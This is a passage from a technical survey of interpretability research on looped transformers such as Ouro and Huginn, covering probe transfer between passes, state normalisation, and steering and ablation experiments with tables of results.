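As a result, extra passes become nearly useless. In the smaller models, perplexity was 5.58 after one pass and 5.59 after four. When Sharma and Vu removed the normalisation before the output matrix, so that the loss depended on the state's size, extra passes reduced perplexity from 5.14 to 4.94. Resetting each token's state to its size after pass 1 barely changed the loss, so the growth itself carried little information.

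### Where the two accounts conflict

Sharma and Vu suggest that a model with normalisation between passes may avoid the problem by construction. They found that the perplexity of Ouro 1.4B stays essentially flat from pass 4 to pass 8. But its MMLU score falls over the same passes, so a model can lose ability while its perplexity stays flat. Viakhirev and colleagues disagree more directly, based on models trained from scratch with and without this normalisation. The table shows the average accuracy on the circuit task of 16 training runs of each kind, all trained with four passes.

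| Normalisation between passes | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 4 | Pass 8 | Pass 16 | Pass 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.932 |
| Yes | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.772 | 0.618 | 0.584 |

The models without normalisation did better, although their states grew by a factor of 4.84, while the norm in the normalised models changed by a factor of only 1.45. On the pointer task, their advantage beyond pass 4 was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant by pass 32.

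Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of failure. Sharma and Vu count it as failure when extra passes stop helping, while Viakhirev and colleagues do so only when extra passes do harm. A loop whose state has almost stopped changing therefore fails by the first standard but not the second. Viakhirev and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. They suggest that as the state grows, each pass changes it by a smaller fraction, so it settles, whereas normalisation keeps the changes from shrinking. They didn't measure the size of these changes, so this explanation remains a guess.

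Additional passes can still help when the state's norm grows. When Sharma and Vu applied the loss only after the last pass, the larger model's state still reached a norm of about 6,000, but the model's loss fell from 5.52 after one pass to 1.54 after four.

The edited Ouro is a poor test of the blind spot, because Ouro learned its weights with the normalisation in place. Its collapse shows that a loop can fail without runaway growth, but it doesn't show that runaway growth is harmless. Neither account fully explains why the unedited Ouro gets worse after pass 4, since that model resets the size of its state on every pass and runs the same loop it was trained with. The state's continued drift is a plausible cause, but it doesn't seem to be the only one, because the larger Thinking model declines steeply even though its tokens mostly settle by the usual criterion.

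### A direction that still works past the trained depth

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) gives more direct evidence about features. Its models have three shared layers and a state of 256 coordinates. The input names a starting entity and a chain of relations, and the model has to find the entity at the end of the chain. Training used inputs of up to 12 tokens. One of the models is a re-read loop that runs one pass per token, so longer inputs also take it past its trained number of passes.

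In this model, the position that gives the answer holds the current entity and updates it on every pass. On inputs of 15 tokens, the model's output matrix decoded the correct intermediate entity from that position every time. The directions that represent entities therefore still matched the output matrix on the extra passes.

Liang and colleagues also found a direction that marks whether the model has already used a relation, and it still works beyond the trained range. They took the average state of a relation token just before its use and subtracted its average state two passes later. They estimated this difference only at positions 5 to 11, within the trained range, and tested it outside that range, at position 14 of 20-token inputs. Replacing the relation's state with its later state, after use, lowered the accuracy of that step to 9.4 per cent. Adding the direction restored accuracy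 to 93.8 per cent, the same as in the unedited model, while a random direction of equal length had no effect.

The match was weaker in the other model, a carry loop, which passes intermediate entities along the chain from one token to the next. On 15-token inputs, the output matrix gave entities within the trained range a peak probability of 0.95 to 1.00, and the two entities beyond it 0.90 to 0.92. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at one position with the state from an input that had a different starting entity. The next entity changed accordingly in 90.6 per cent of cases at position 5, but in only 56.25 per cent at position 12, which is past the trained range. Entities beyond the trained range were still almost as easy to decode, but the following step used them much less reliably.

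## Using one probe on several passes

A monitor for a looped model takes the least work to build if one probe works on every pass. The most thorough test of this was on Ouro, where probes fitted on passes 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, but probes fitted on pass 1 do badly on later passes. The most likely reason is that the first pass represents the concept only weakly, although a partial change of direction after that pass is still possible.

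### The transfer matrix

Let T(i, j) be the accuracy on pass j of a probe fitted on pass i, with the layer held fixed. The diagonal entries T(j, j) are the accuracies of native probes, which are fitted and tested on the same pass. Neuroscientists make the same kind of table from brain recordings, with moments in time instead of passes, and call the method temporal generalisation.

Good results on the diagonal are not evidence that the passes share a direction, because each native probe finds whichever direction the model uses on its own pass. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* similarly describes how two decoders of brain activity, trained at different moments, can each work at their own moment and fail at the other's.

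The baseline for T(i, j) should be T(j, j), the native probe's result on pass j, because a concept can be easier to read on one pass than on another. Even with this baseline, failed transfer in one direction is ambiguous. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* treats failed transfer as a sign of a different format only "under the assumption of stable noise". *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* looks for failure in both directions before concluding that the code has changed.

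### Moving probes between Ouro's passes

Kirin filled in this matrix for Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro 2.6B-Thinking with further reinforcement learning. The probes ranked candidate answers to the same question, in groups drawn from five domains: alignment, reasoning, mathematics, coding and logic. Each domain had 250 groups for training, 60 for choosing settings and 120 for testing. Kirin averaged the state over all tokens of a candidate and compared two candidates A and B with the score

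s(A, B) = w·(h_A − h_B)

A probe succeeds on a group if its top candidate is one of the best. Chance is 28 per cent.

Native probes at layers 8, 16 and 24 succeeded on 40 to 43 per cent of groups on pass 1, 56 to 58 per cent on pass 2 and 60 to 63 per cent on pass 3. On pass 3 they did about as well as the probes at layers 36 and 47 did on pass 4 (64 and 61 per cent). Kirin fitted probes at those two later layers only on pass 4, so the transfer results cover only the first half of the block. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between a moved probe and the native probe for the pass where the moved probe was tested.

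| Fitted on → tested on | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 → pass 2 | −10.2 | −11.2 | −8.5 |
| Pass 1 → pass 3 | −23.4 | −13.5 | −8.7 |
| Pass 1 → pass 4 | −21.1 | −13.1 | −10.8 |
| Pass 2 → pass 4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Pass 3 → pass 4 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Pass 4 → pass 1 | −4.5 | −2.1 | +0.9 |

Moving a probe among passes 2, 3 and 4 caused no measurable drop in performance in either direction. An earlier version of the paper included only moves to later passes, and Kirin concluded from them that pass 1 stores the ranking in different coordinates. Kirin withdrew that conclusion because of the results from moving probes back to pass 1.

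The losses in the top three rows are relative to the native probes. At layer 24, the probe from pass 1 succeeded on 42 per cent of groups on pass 1 and about 50 per cent on pass 4. At layer 16, it rose from 43 to about 49 per cent. The native probes improved much more. At layer 8, the moved probe stayed at about 40 per cent.

Kirin found the same forward pattern in three other Ouro models (the base and Thinking versions of Ouro 2.6B, and Ouro 1.4B) but didn't run the reverse moves on them. Probes trained on Ouro-RLTT also worked on the other two 2.6B models, scoring within 2.8 points of probes trained on those models, so the reinforcement learning didn't create the direction. In Huginn, accuracy at the end of the block rose from 33 per cent on pass 1 to 44 per cent on pass 8, and a probe trained on pass 1 lost 9.3 points on pass 8. This resembles the Ouro result, but the Huginn test also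 lacked the reverse moves and covered only eight passes, a quarter of the average number used in Huginn's training.

Kirin also points to a result from Ouro's developers that shows the same asymmetry, in which early passes can use what late passes store but not the other way round. Ouro normally stores separate attention keys and values for each pass. When all passes of Ouro 1.4B share the keys and values from the last pass, accuracy on GSM8K hardly changes. When they share those from the first pass, accuracy falls from 78.9 to 18.7 per cent.

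### A faint signal or a different direction

A calculation shows why a faint signal produces this asymmetry. Suppose the state of a better answer differs from that of a worse one by a shift along u, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The shift has length 0.5 on pass 1 and 1.5 on pass 4. Each probe is the average difference over 4,096 training pairs. In 2,048 dimensions, the sampling error of that average has length about √(2048/4096) = 0.71. The cosine between the probe and u is therefore 0.58 on pass 1 and 0.90 on pass 4. The table shows how often each probe ranks a new pair correctly.

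| Fitted on | Tested on | u stays the same | u turns by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | Pass 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pass 4 | Pass 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pass 1 | Pass 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Pass 4 | Pass 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the direction is the same, the early probe scores 10 points below the native probe on pass 4, while the late probe beats the native probe on pass 1. If the direction has turned, both moved probes perform at chance. Signal strength has a similar effect in vision research. In *Fixational eye movements predict visual sensitivity*, classifiers trained on higher-contrast stimuli did better overall when tested across all contrasts, though training and testing at the same contrast gave the smallest errors.

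On pass 1, however, Ouro's late probes only match the native ones, and a noisy probe is easy to match. In the example above, the pass 4 probe would still match the native probe on pass 1 if u had turned by 50 degrees between the two passes. Kirin's results therefore rule out a large turn at layers 16 and 24 but allow a moderate one between pass 1 and the later passes.

The evidence for a shared direction is even weaker at layer 8. Kirin trained a few control probes on shuffled labels, and for unknown reasons they scored 33 to 42 per cent, well above chance, so 28 per cent is too low a baseline. On pass 1 at layer 8, the shuffled control scored 34.7 per cent. Subtracting the losses from the native accuracy of 40 per cent puts the probes from passes 3 and 4 at about 33 and 36 per cent, about the same as the control. Layer 8 may have a common direction, but these probes don't show it on pass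 1. The evidence is stronger at layer 24, where the probe from pass 1 scored 50 per cent on pass 4 and the shuffled control scored 33.

A faint signal at layer 8 is unsurprising on the first pass, because the state has been through only 8 layers since the token embeddings, compared with 56 at the same layer on pass 2.

Changes in the background could also produce the asymmetry:

- **A shift in the average state** can't be responsible. Kirin's score uses the difference between two states from the same pass, so anything added to both cancels.
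- **A uniform change of scale** multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking alone. But it could affect training. Kirin fitted the probes to unscaled states with 60 steps of the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by a similar amount per step however large the states are. Sixty steps may bring a probe closer to its best fit on one pass than on another.
- **A change in covariance** remains possible. Let the difference between a better and a worse answer average (1, 1) on both passes. On pass 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in both coordinates, and on pass 4 it is 0.5 in the first and 3 in the second. With unlimited training data, the pass 1 probe weights the coordinates equally, while the pass 4 probe relies almost entirely on the first. Moving the early probe to pass 4 lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.74, and moving the late probe to pass 1 lowers it only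 from 0.76 to 0.70.

The last example has about the same losses as layer 8, even though there is no estimation error and u doesn't move. So the feature also stays where it was under the strongest alternative to the faint-signal explanation. Which explanation is right still matters for a monitor, because collecting more data on pass 1 would fix a noisy probe but not a changed background.

The results also cover only one target. Many of the wrong candidates in coding and mathematics were deliberately corrupted versions of correct answers, so the probes may partly detect signs of corruption. In a small test on 16 questions, the probes were at or below chance at identifying which of the model's own answers were correct (AUROC 0.35 to 0.48). A direction that ranks answers also may not improve them, and Kirin's attempts to steer with probe directions failed.

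### Two errors that inflate probe accuracy

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an earlier paper that had reported very accurate readouts from Ouro 2.6B-Thinking. The task was to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. Kirin uses a bias-free score and strict data splits in response to mistakes in that earlier work.

The most accurate readout was a small nonlinear network that took both replies as input. Their order was random in training, but in testing the preferred reply always came first. The network's accuracy was 94.9 per cent in that order and 19.2 per cent with the order reversed. In three quarters of the pairs, it chose whichever reply came first. Averaging its outputs over both orders gave its real accuracy, 64.7 per cent.

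An earlier check missed this position bias because it relied on the correlation between scores before and after swapping the replies. That correlation was −0.94, consistent with a sound comparison, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, and the bias was a constant that favoured the first reply. Swapping A and B only flips the sign of the linear score w·(h_A − h_B), so that score can't have this bias.

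The other error was group leakage. The original analysis made several rows from each pair of replies and then split the rows at random, which left many test rows with rows from the same pair in the training set. Splitting by pair lowered the accuracy of a linear probe from 84.5 to about 61 per cent.

Leakage is especially dangerous for a transfer matrix. A probe trained on a sibling of a test item can label that item correctly from a shared feature, such as its topic. The topic may well be readable in the same way on every pass, so the matrix would look uniform even if the representation of the concept under study changed. Leakage can also occur between passes, because the same text produces a state on every pass. If a text is in the training set for pass 1 and the test set for pass 4, the off-diagonal entries leak even though each pass has a clean split.

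### The output head as a shared probe

Every looped language model already has one readout that works across passes, its output head. In Ouro, this is the final normalisation and the output matrix. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately this readout answers ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice science questions when it decodes earlier passes. For Parcae and Huginn, the readout also includes the coda, so it isn't linear.

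| Model | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 4 | Pass 8 | Pass 16 | Pass 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 38.7 | 54.9 | 60.4 | – | – | – |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48.0 | 62.3 | 66.2 | – | – | – |
| Parcae 1.3B | 32.3 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Huginn | 22.8 | 22.1 | 30.1 | 33.5 | 37.2 | 37.5 |

These figures form a single row of a transfer matrix, with no native probes for comparison. The low scores on pass 1 could mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet, or that the answer lies in directions the head doesn't read. The first explanation seems more likely for Huginn, because the probes that Blayney and colleagues fitted separately to each pass also became more accurate on a similar test over about the first ten passes.

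The head works at the ends of passes but not at the layers inside them. Liu and colleagues measured how far its prediction at each point in Ouro 1.4B was from the final one, on a scale from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit (no overlap). The distance was 0.71, 0.13 and 0.013 bits at the ends of passes 1, 2 and 3. It averaged 0.57 to 0.84 bits at the layers inside the passes, and was as large there in the last pass as in the first. This fits Wang and Reid's evidence that the states at the ends of Ouro's passes are specialised for decoding.

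The head works across passes partly because Ouro's training loss covers all four, which in effect makes the head a probe fitted on all of them together.

Liu and colleagues use the shared readout to improve the model's answers. If z₁ and z₄ are the logits after Ouro's first and last passes, they choose the next token from

z′ = z₄ + ω(z₄ − z₁)

which continues the change that the loop has made, with ω setting how far. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a version that sets ω separately for each token raised the accuracy of Ouro 2.6B-Thinking from 61.9 to 73.3 per cent. The subtraction makes sense only because a logit refers to the same token on every pass.

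Subtracting the states themselves is riskier. In Huginn, subtracting the state after pass 1 lowered average accuracy on seven tests by 0.58 points, while subtracting the state after pass 6 raised it by 0.83. Huginn starts from random noise, and much of the difference between its first and last states is the removal of that noise. The coda filters the noise out, so the logits from pass 1 are still useful. The state therefore moves a long way along directions that the readout ignores.

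More passes don't always make a concept easier to read. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) ran four Ouro models for 1 to 8 passes and fitted new linear probes for each number of passes, at a layer 80 per cent of the way through the network. The probes predicted whether replies were safe and whether mathematical answers were correct. Their accuracy slowly declined with more passes, while the models' own verbal verdicts generally improved. A change of direction can't explain the decline, because each probe was fitted to the number of passes it was tested on, so the concepts became harder to read linearly at that layer.

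Kirin's accuracies rose over the first three passes, but they come from earlier layers and a different task. Half of the range of passes in *Loop as a Bridge* also lies beyond the four used to train Ouro. The best pass for a monitor may therefore depend on the concept and the layer.

### A changing value or a changing code

A probe can also fail on another pass because the state contains a different answer. If a model solves a problem one step per pass, a probe for the final result should fail on early passes even if the model encodes every intermediate result in the same way. What the intermediate result should be is rarely clear from natural text.

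Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Inside the Loop* by using a task in which every step has a known answer. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle through 16 numbered nodes. It then gives a starting node and a number of links to follow, or hops, and the model has to name the node it reaches. To find the node eight hops away, the model has to pass through seven others. Sesodia and colleagues trained small carry loops on this task, with a learned signal for the pass number and a loss only on the final output. They mostly analyze a model with four shared layers and eight passes.

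Sesodia and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and every hop, and subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels from each probe's accuracy. The nodes became readable in order, at roughly one hop per pass. The first hop took about two passes, and the model later caught up by making two hops in one pass. A model with eight layers and four passes made several hops per pass. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers. In the run they describe in detail, all of these nodes became readable between layers 26 and 30.

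Each of these probes was trained for its own layer and hop, so the orderly sequence shows only that the value changes, not whether the code does. The output head is the same on every pass, so it provides evidence about the code. In one training run of the eight-pass model, when the loop was stopped after pass t, the head output the node at hop t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The current node therefore stayed in directions that the head could read while its value changed on every pass. A probe trained on pass 7 to read the final answer would have appeared to fail on pass 4, but only because its output was compared with the final answer instead of the node at hop 4.

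In most other runs the head produced only the final answer, even though probes could usually find the intermediate nodes. The model probably stores those nodes in directions that barely affect the head's output, so a probe fitted on final answers could miss them. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues' failure to find step-by-step reasoning in Huginn is only limited evidence that it is absent, since they used two lenses but no fitted probes.

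Nodes that the model has already passed are a harder case. Probes could still read each one for about two more passes, but in the run where the head followed the route, it never gave passed nodes more than 0.10 of its probability. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the head reads only the current node from a state that still contains earlier ones. If so, a node may move to a new direction once the model has passed it. But probabilities can make such a change look larger than it is. If a passed node keeps its direction and its logit is 3 below the current node's, the head gives it a probability of only about 0.05.

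A transfer test could settle this by applying the probe for the node at hop 3, fitted at the end of pass 3, to the state at the end of pass 5. If the probe now predicts the node at hop 5, the direction represents whichever node is current. If it still predicts the node at hop 3, that node has kept its direction. The published probing experiments don't include this comparison.

Sesodia and colleagues checked that the model uses the states they probed. They took the states at the answer position from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node, and copied them into the original run after the same pass. If the model uses these states, it should then complete the other prompt's route. On six-hop questions, it always did so when they copied the states after pass 2 or later in two training runs, and after pass 6 in a third. The states therefore affect the answer, but this doesn't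 test whether the passes share a code, because the states were copied between prompts and not between passes.

A second version of the experiment used a prompt with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node and each later pass looked up the next link in the prompt, the model should have followed one cycle before the copy and the other after it. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19 per cent of cases in that run. So the state probably carries more than the current node, and a probe that reads the node correctly on every pass would still miss part of what the next pass needs.

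### A procedure for testing a probe across passes

1. Keep the layer fixed and record the pass. Where the task has known intermediate steps, label each state with the value that should be present on that pass, not with the final answer.

2. Split the data by source item and use the same split on every pass. For paired comparisons, use a score that changes sign when the two items change places.

3. Subtract each pass's average state, then repeat the analysis with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation on that pass. Both need only unlabelled text. If the rescaling repairs the transfer, the cause was probably a difference in scale. Report both versions, because rescaling the coordinates unequally also changes the angles between directions.

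4. Fill in the whole matrix, including moves to earlier passes, and compare every entry with the native probe and with probes trained on shuffled labels. Several shuffled fits per entry are better than one, as the unexplained 42 per cent in Kirin's controls shows. Good transfer from late to early passes combined with poor transfer the other way suggests a faint early signal or a changed background.

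5. If transfer fails both ways between passes with good native probes, use the Procrustes test described earlier to see whether the turned probe Qw works better than the unchanged probe w. If neither works, the change may involve stretching, or the two native probes may be reading different cues.

6. For a monitor, fit the probe on a late pass or on several passes together. In Ouro, a late pass is enough for ranking answers. Pooling gives more training examples, but it can hide a change of direction. If a concept has equally strong, perpendicular directions on two passes, a probe along their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each and may work tolerably on both. If the concept turns by 90 degrees on each of four passes, the four directions cancel and the pooled average contains nothing. Checking the pooled probe against the native one on every pass reveals both problems.

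## Steering and ablation across passes

Steering across passes is harder than probing, because every remaining pass works on the edited state. A vector added on pass 2 may have faded by pass 4, or the block may have recomputed the old content. Adding the vector on every pass prevents some of this, but it can produce a much larger change than the researcher intended.

### How large the dose becomes

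Suppose each pass keeps a fraction ρ of a vector v that a researcher adds to the state. A single write leaves ρ^k of v after k passes. If the researcher adds v again after every pass, the total after n writes is v multiplied by

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1) = (1 − ρ^n)/(1 − ρ)

which approaches 1/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1.

| ρ | Left of one write after 4 passes | Total after 4 writes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
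| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.892 | 0.63 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | none |

With ρ = 0.5, a single write almost disappears within four passes, and the total from repeated writes never exceeds twice the dose. With ρ = 1, writes don't fade, so the total grows by a full dose with each write.

The middle row uses a measurement from Huginn. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that random noise in Huginn's state shrinks to 0.892 of its size on each pass. The noise didn't shrink in any of the other four configurations tested, and in one it grew by a factor of 1.069 per pass. At that rate, a single write would be 31 per cent larger after four passes. A particular steering vector may fade faster or slower than random noise.

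The value of ρ has to be measured, even in Parcae, which has an explicit factor for how much of the old state to carry over. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* points out that the spectral radius of the full loop Jacobian is generally larger than this factor, because the nonlinear block also passes on part of the state.

Adding a steering vector on every pass can change the direction of its accumulated effect as well as the size. If a pass keeps 0.9 of one coordinate and 0.5 of another, adding (1, 1) on every pass builds up to (10, 2), 34 degrees away from the intended direction. In general, adding v on every pass builds up to (I − J)⁻¹v, where J is the Jacobian of one pass, as in an equilibrium network. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves this formula for small constant pushes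 in a different kind of loop, where a diffusion model feeds its own estimate back in.

In ordinary transformers, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. On such a curve, doubling a low strength might raise the probability from 12 to 50 per cent, and doubling it again might raise it to 98 per cent. A steering vector that loses half its size between passes can therefore lose most of its effect.

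### Wrong direction, decay and reconstruction

A vector that works on one pass can fail on another for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | the edit has little effect even on the pass where the researcher makes it | fit a new direction for that pass |
| Decay | the added component shrinks, whatever the prompt | write again on later passes |
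| Reconstruction | the block computes the old content again from the prompt or the rest of the state | hold the edit until the last pass, or edit what the block computes the content from |

Removing a feature requires a more accurate direction than adding one. If v has a cosine of c with the feature's real direction, only a fraction c of v's length lies along that direction when v is added, and projecting v out removes only c² of the feature. At a cosine of 0.9, addition is 90 per cent effective and removal 81 per cent, and at 0.5 they fall to 50 and 25 per cent. *Steering a Loop* (Suiche, 2026) reports cosines of 0.25 to 0.6 between steering directions from different passes of a two-pass model. For Ouro, it reports 0.45 to 0.52 between pass 1 and later passes, and 0.86 to 0.976 among the later passes. As with probes, a low cosine can also come from a noisy estimate on an early pass.

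Decay and reconstruction can look identical. Suppose a pass keeps half of a concept's strength x and adds 1 because the prompt supports the concept:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1

The strength settles at 2. If a researcher sets it to 0, it returns to 1 after one pass, 1.5 after two and 1.88 after four. The edit decays at the same rate as the old content returns. A nonlinear block can rebuild a concept faster. If it computes the concept as the product of two clues, as in the earlier example, the concept returns completely in one pass, even though the clues don't fade.

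One can distinguish decay from reconstruction by adding the steering vector to a prompt that suggests no competing content. If the vector fades there too, the cause is decay. If it fades only when the prompt supports a different concept, the cause is reconstruction.

### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid tested edits to the intermediate concept a model needs to answer a question, such as swapping one country for another when the answer depends on the country. They took the state's component along the lens direction of the original concept and moved it to the lens direction of the new one, at every token and throughout the middle layers of a pass. They counted a trial as a success if the model gave the answer that the new concept implies.

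The swap transfers a component the state already has, so its effect should build up much less with repetition than the effect of adding a vector. Without decay, a vector added at the same 17 middle layers on each of three passes would reach 51 times its original size.

| Passes with the swap in Ouro 2.6B | Successful trials out of 192 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 | 38% | 31–45% |
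| 2 only | 40 | 21% | 15–27% |
| 3 only | – | 29% | 23–36% |
| 4 only | 48 | 25% | 19–31% |

Holding the swap over all three passes brought Ouro's success rate close to that of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, where 42 per cent of swaps worked. The intervals for single passes overlap, so it is uncertain which pass is best.

The failures on passes 2 and 4 have different causes. Wang and Reid tracked the ranks of the original and new answers at the end of every pass. In failed trials where they swapped the concept only on pass 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass, then fell to rank 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. The edit worked at first, but later passes reconstructed the old content.

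Reconstruction can't explain the failures on pass 4, because no pass follows it. In those trials, the original answer was already at rank 1 when pass 4 began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. The state probably already contained the finished answer along other directions, which swapping the intermediate concept doesn't change. This is closer to the wrong-direction problem, although the swapped direction may be accurate for the concept itself. On pass 3, both problems probably contribute.

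Holding the swap over all three passes helped some categories much more than others. For countries, a single pass was usually enough, with 31 of 48 trials succeeding on pass 2 alone and 30 on pass 4 alone, compared with 33 over all three. Nearly all the extra successes came from months (16 over all three passes, 0 on pass 2 alone and 12 on pass 4 alone) and animals (24, 9 and 6). Swaps between numbers never worked. The claim that an edit has to span every remaining pass therefore rests on months and animals.

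Overlapping directions may account for part of this. The average cosine between lens directions was 0.36 for countries, 0.39 for animals, 0.64 for numbers and 0.67 for months. If a swap subtracts the component along one direction and adds the same amount along another, about two thirds of the original reading remains when the cosine is 0.67. But animals behaved very differently from countries at almost the same cosine, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

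Doubling the edit's strength lowered the success rate in Ouro over passes 2 to 4 from 38 to 7 per cent. The stronger edit may have produced states that the shared block can't process properly, but Wang and Reid didn't isolate the cause.

### Only the end of the loop matters in Huginn

Wang and Reid made the same swaps in the last three windows of a 16-pass Huginn run, where a window is the one or two passes before a lens's target. The swaps succeeded in 25 of 192 trials (13 per cent). Swapping only in the last window gave the same 25 successes, with the same number in every category. Swapping only in the second-to-last window, which ends four passes earlier, succeeded in 5 trials. Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unedited questions correctly, so the low overall success rate partly reflects its poor accuracy on the task even without swaps.

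Reconstruction explains the earlier edit's failure better than a wrong direction or simple decay. Every pass recomputes the answer from the injected prompt, which the swap leaves unchanged. A wrong direction is unlikely to be the cause, since lenses at matching distances from different targets are nearly identical. Simple decay fits poorly because a random push retains 0.892 of itself on each pass, which would leave 63 per cent after four passes. Part of the edit could still be present in the final state, but in a form that depends on the prompt and no longer promotes the new concept.

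Huginn was nevertheless the easiest model to redirect when it was about to name the concept being replaced. After the swap, the new concept was among the five most likely tokens in 124 of 126 trials, compared with 80 per cent in Ouro and 69 per cent in Qwen. Adding a concept that the model wasn't already computing was much harder. Wang and Reid added such concepts at the user's instruction and checked whether the model could report them. Ouro's top prediction was the added concept in 31 per cent of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100, although the strongest additions improved their median rank from 40,666 to 16,258.

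Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to being trained with a loss after every pass, since Qwen failed this test as well. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. Ouro also has no injected prompt that could overwrite an added concept.

### Removing one direction or ten

Ablation removes the component of the hidden state h along a unit vector d, instead of adding one, by replacing h with h − (h·d)d. Doing this twice in a row has the same effect as doing it once, so repeated ablation doesn't accumulate, but later passes can restore the removed component.

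Wang and Reid first removed the lens direction of the concept the question was about. They then removed ten lens directions at once, choosing at each layer and token the ten that together best rebuild the state. The table shows how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

| Where the removal applies | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, passes 2–4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
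| Ouro, pass 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, pass 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Removing one direction from the middle layers of Ouro's pass 2 changed no answers, but removing ten there left only 6 of the 42 answers intact. The first result therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use those layers for these questions. Wang and Reid conclude that later passes can reconstruct one missing concept but not the wider content. This makes sense for a carry loop, where the block can only recompute a concept from what remains in the state.

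Huginn lost almost nothing when we stopped removing the same ten directions four passes before the output, as expected if the injected prompt supplies the missing content again. The contrast between 6 of 42 and 27 of 28 is some of the clearest evidence that the two models recover from edits in different ways.

The ten-direction test also differs from the single-direction test in how the directions were chosen. The single direction belongs to a concept the researchers named in advance, while the ten are the most prominent in each state and may include the answer itself. As a control, Wang and Reid removed the directions of ten random tokens, which left 37 of 42 answers intact in Ouro and 26 of 28 in Huginn. But random directions account for much less of the state than the ten that best rebuild it, so some of the damage could come from how much was removed rather than what it meant. A control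 that removes an equal share of the state would settle this.

### A learned map that selects the next step

A steering vector adds the same thing to every state. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tests a more flexible edit, a linear map S that changes the state before a frozen pass:

h(t+1) = F(S(h(t)))

S consists of a scale for each coordinate, a matrix of rank 48 and a constant vector. It acts on each token separately, so any information from other tokens has to come through the frozen block's attention.

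The main experiment used one of the small models that follow links in a graph. After six passes, the model had found the node eight links from the start. The researchers trained one map to make a seventh pass move one link further, and another to make it move two. On new graphs, the seventh pass reached the next node in 48.2 per cent of cases without a map and 99.6 per cent with the one-link map. With the two-link map, it reached the node two links further in 98.2 per cent of cases.

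To find out how the map works, the researchers copied attention patterns between runs but left the values that attention retrieves unchanged. Copying patterns from a two-link run into a one-link run raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent, averaged over three models. The reverse copy raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. The map works largely by changing which tokens the next pass attends to, although the copied patterns don't reproduce its full effect.

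A similar experiment used Ouro 2.6B, lightly fine-tuned on stories in which people pass a letter from one to another up to four times. The model answered none of 256 questions about eight transfers correctly without steering, but answered 251 correctly when a map trained on up to eight transfers was applied before passes 2 to 4. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads on pass 4 from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers.

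Steering is less reliable when a map is applied repeatedly. In the graph model, applying the one-link map on two successive passes reached the right node in 93.6 per cent of cases. In a separate test with a third application, accuracy was 56.3 per cent for the one-link map and 23.6 per cent for the two-link map. The maps were trained on states from unsteered passes, and each steered pass may produce a state less like those. Training a map for repeated use helped only on the passes covered in training. In a group of twelve similar models, accuracy on new graphs was 97.4 per cent on passes 9 to 16, which the map's training covered, and 35.1 per cent on passes 17 to 32.

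How well a map works also depends on how the model learned the task. The researchers trained five pairs of graph models that differed only in whether the loss also covered the intermediate nodes.

| Training of the frozen model | One-link map | Two-link map |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on every intermediate node | 100% | 13.2% |
| Loss on the final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |

Models that learned to move one link per pass are easy to steer towards moving one link and hard to steer towards moving two. This supports the researchers' view that the map mostly selects among computations the block has already learned. A failed steering attempt may therefore be due more to the block's limits than to the choice of direction. These results don't show that features rotate between passes on their own, because the maps impose the change from outside.

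### Failed attempts to steer Ouro towards correct answers

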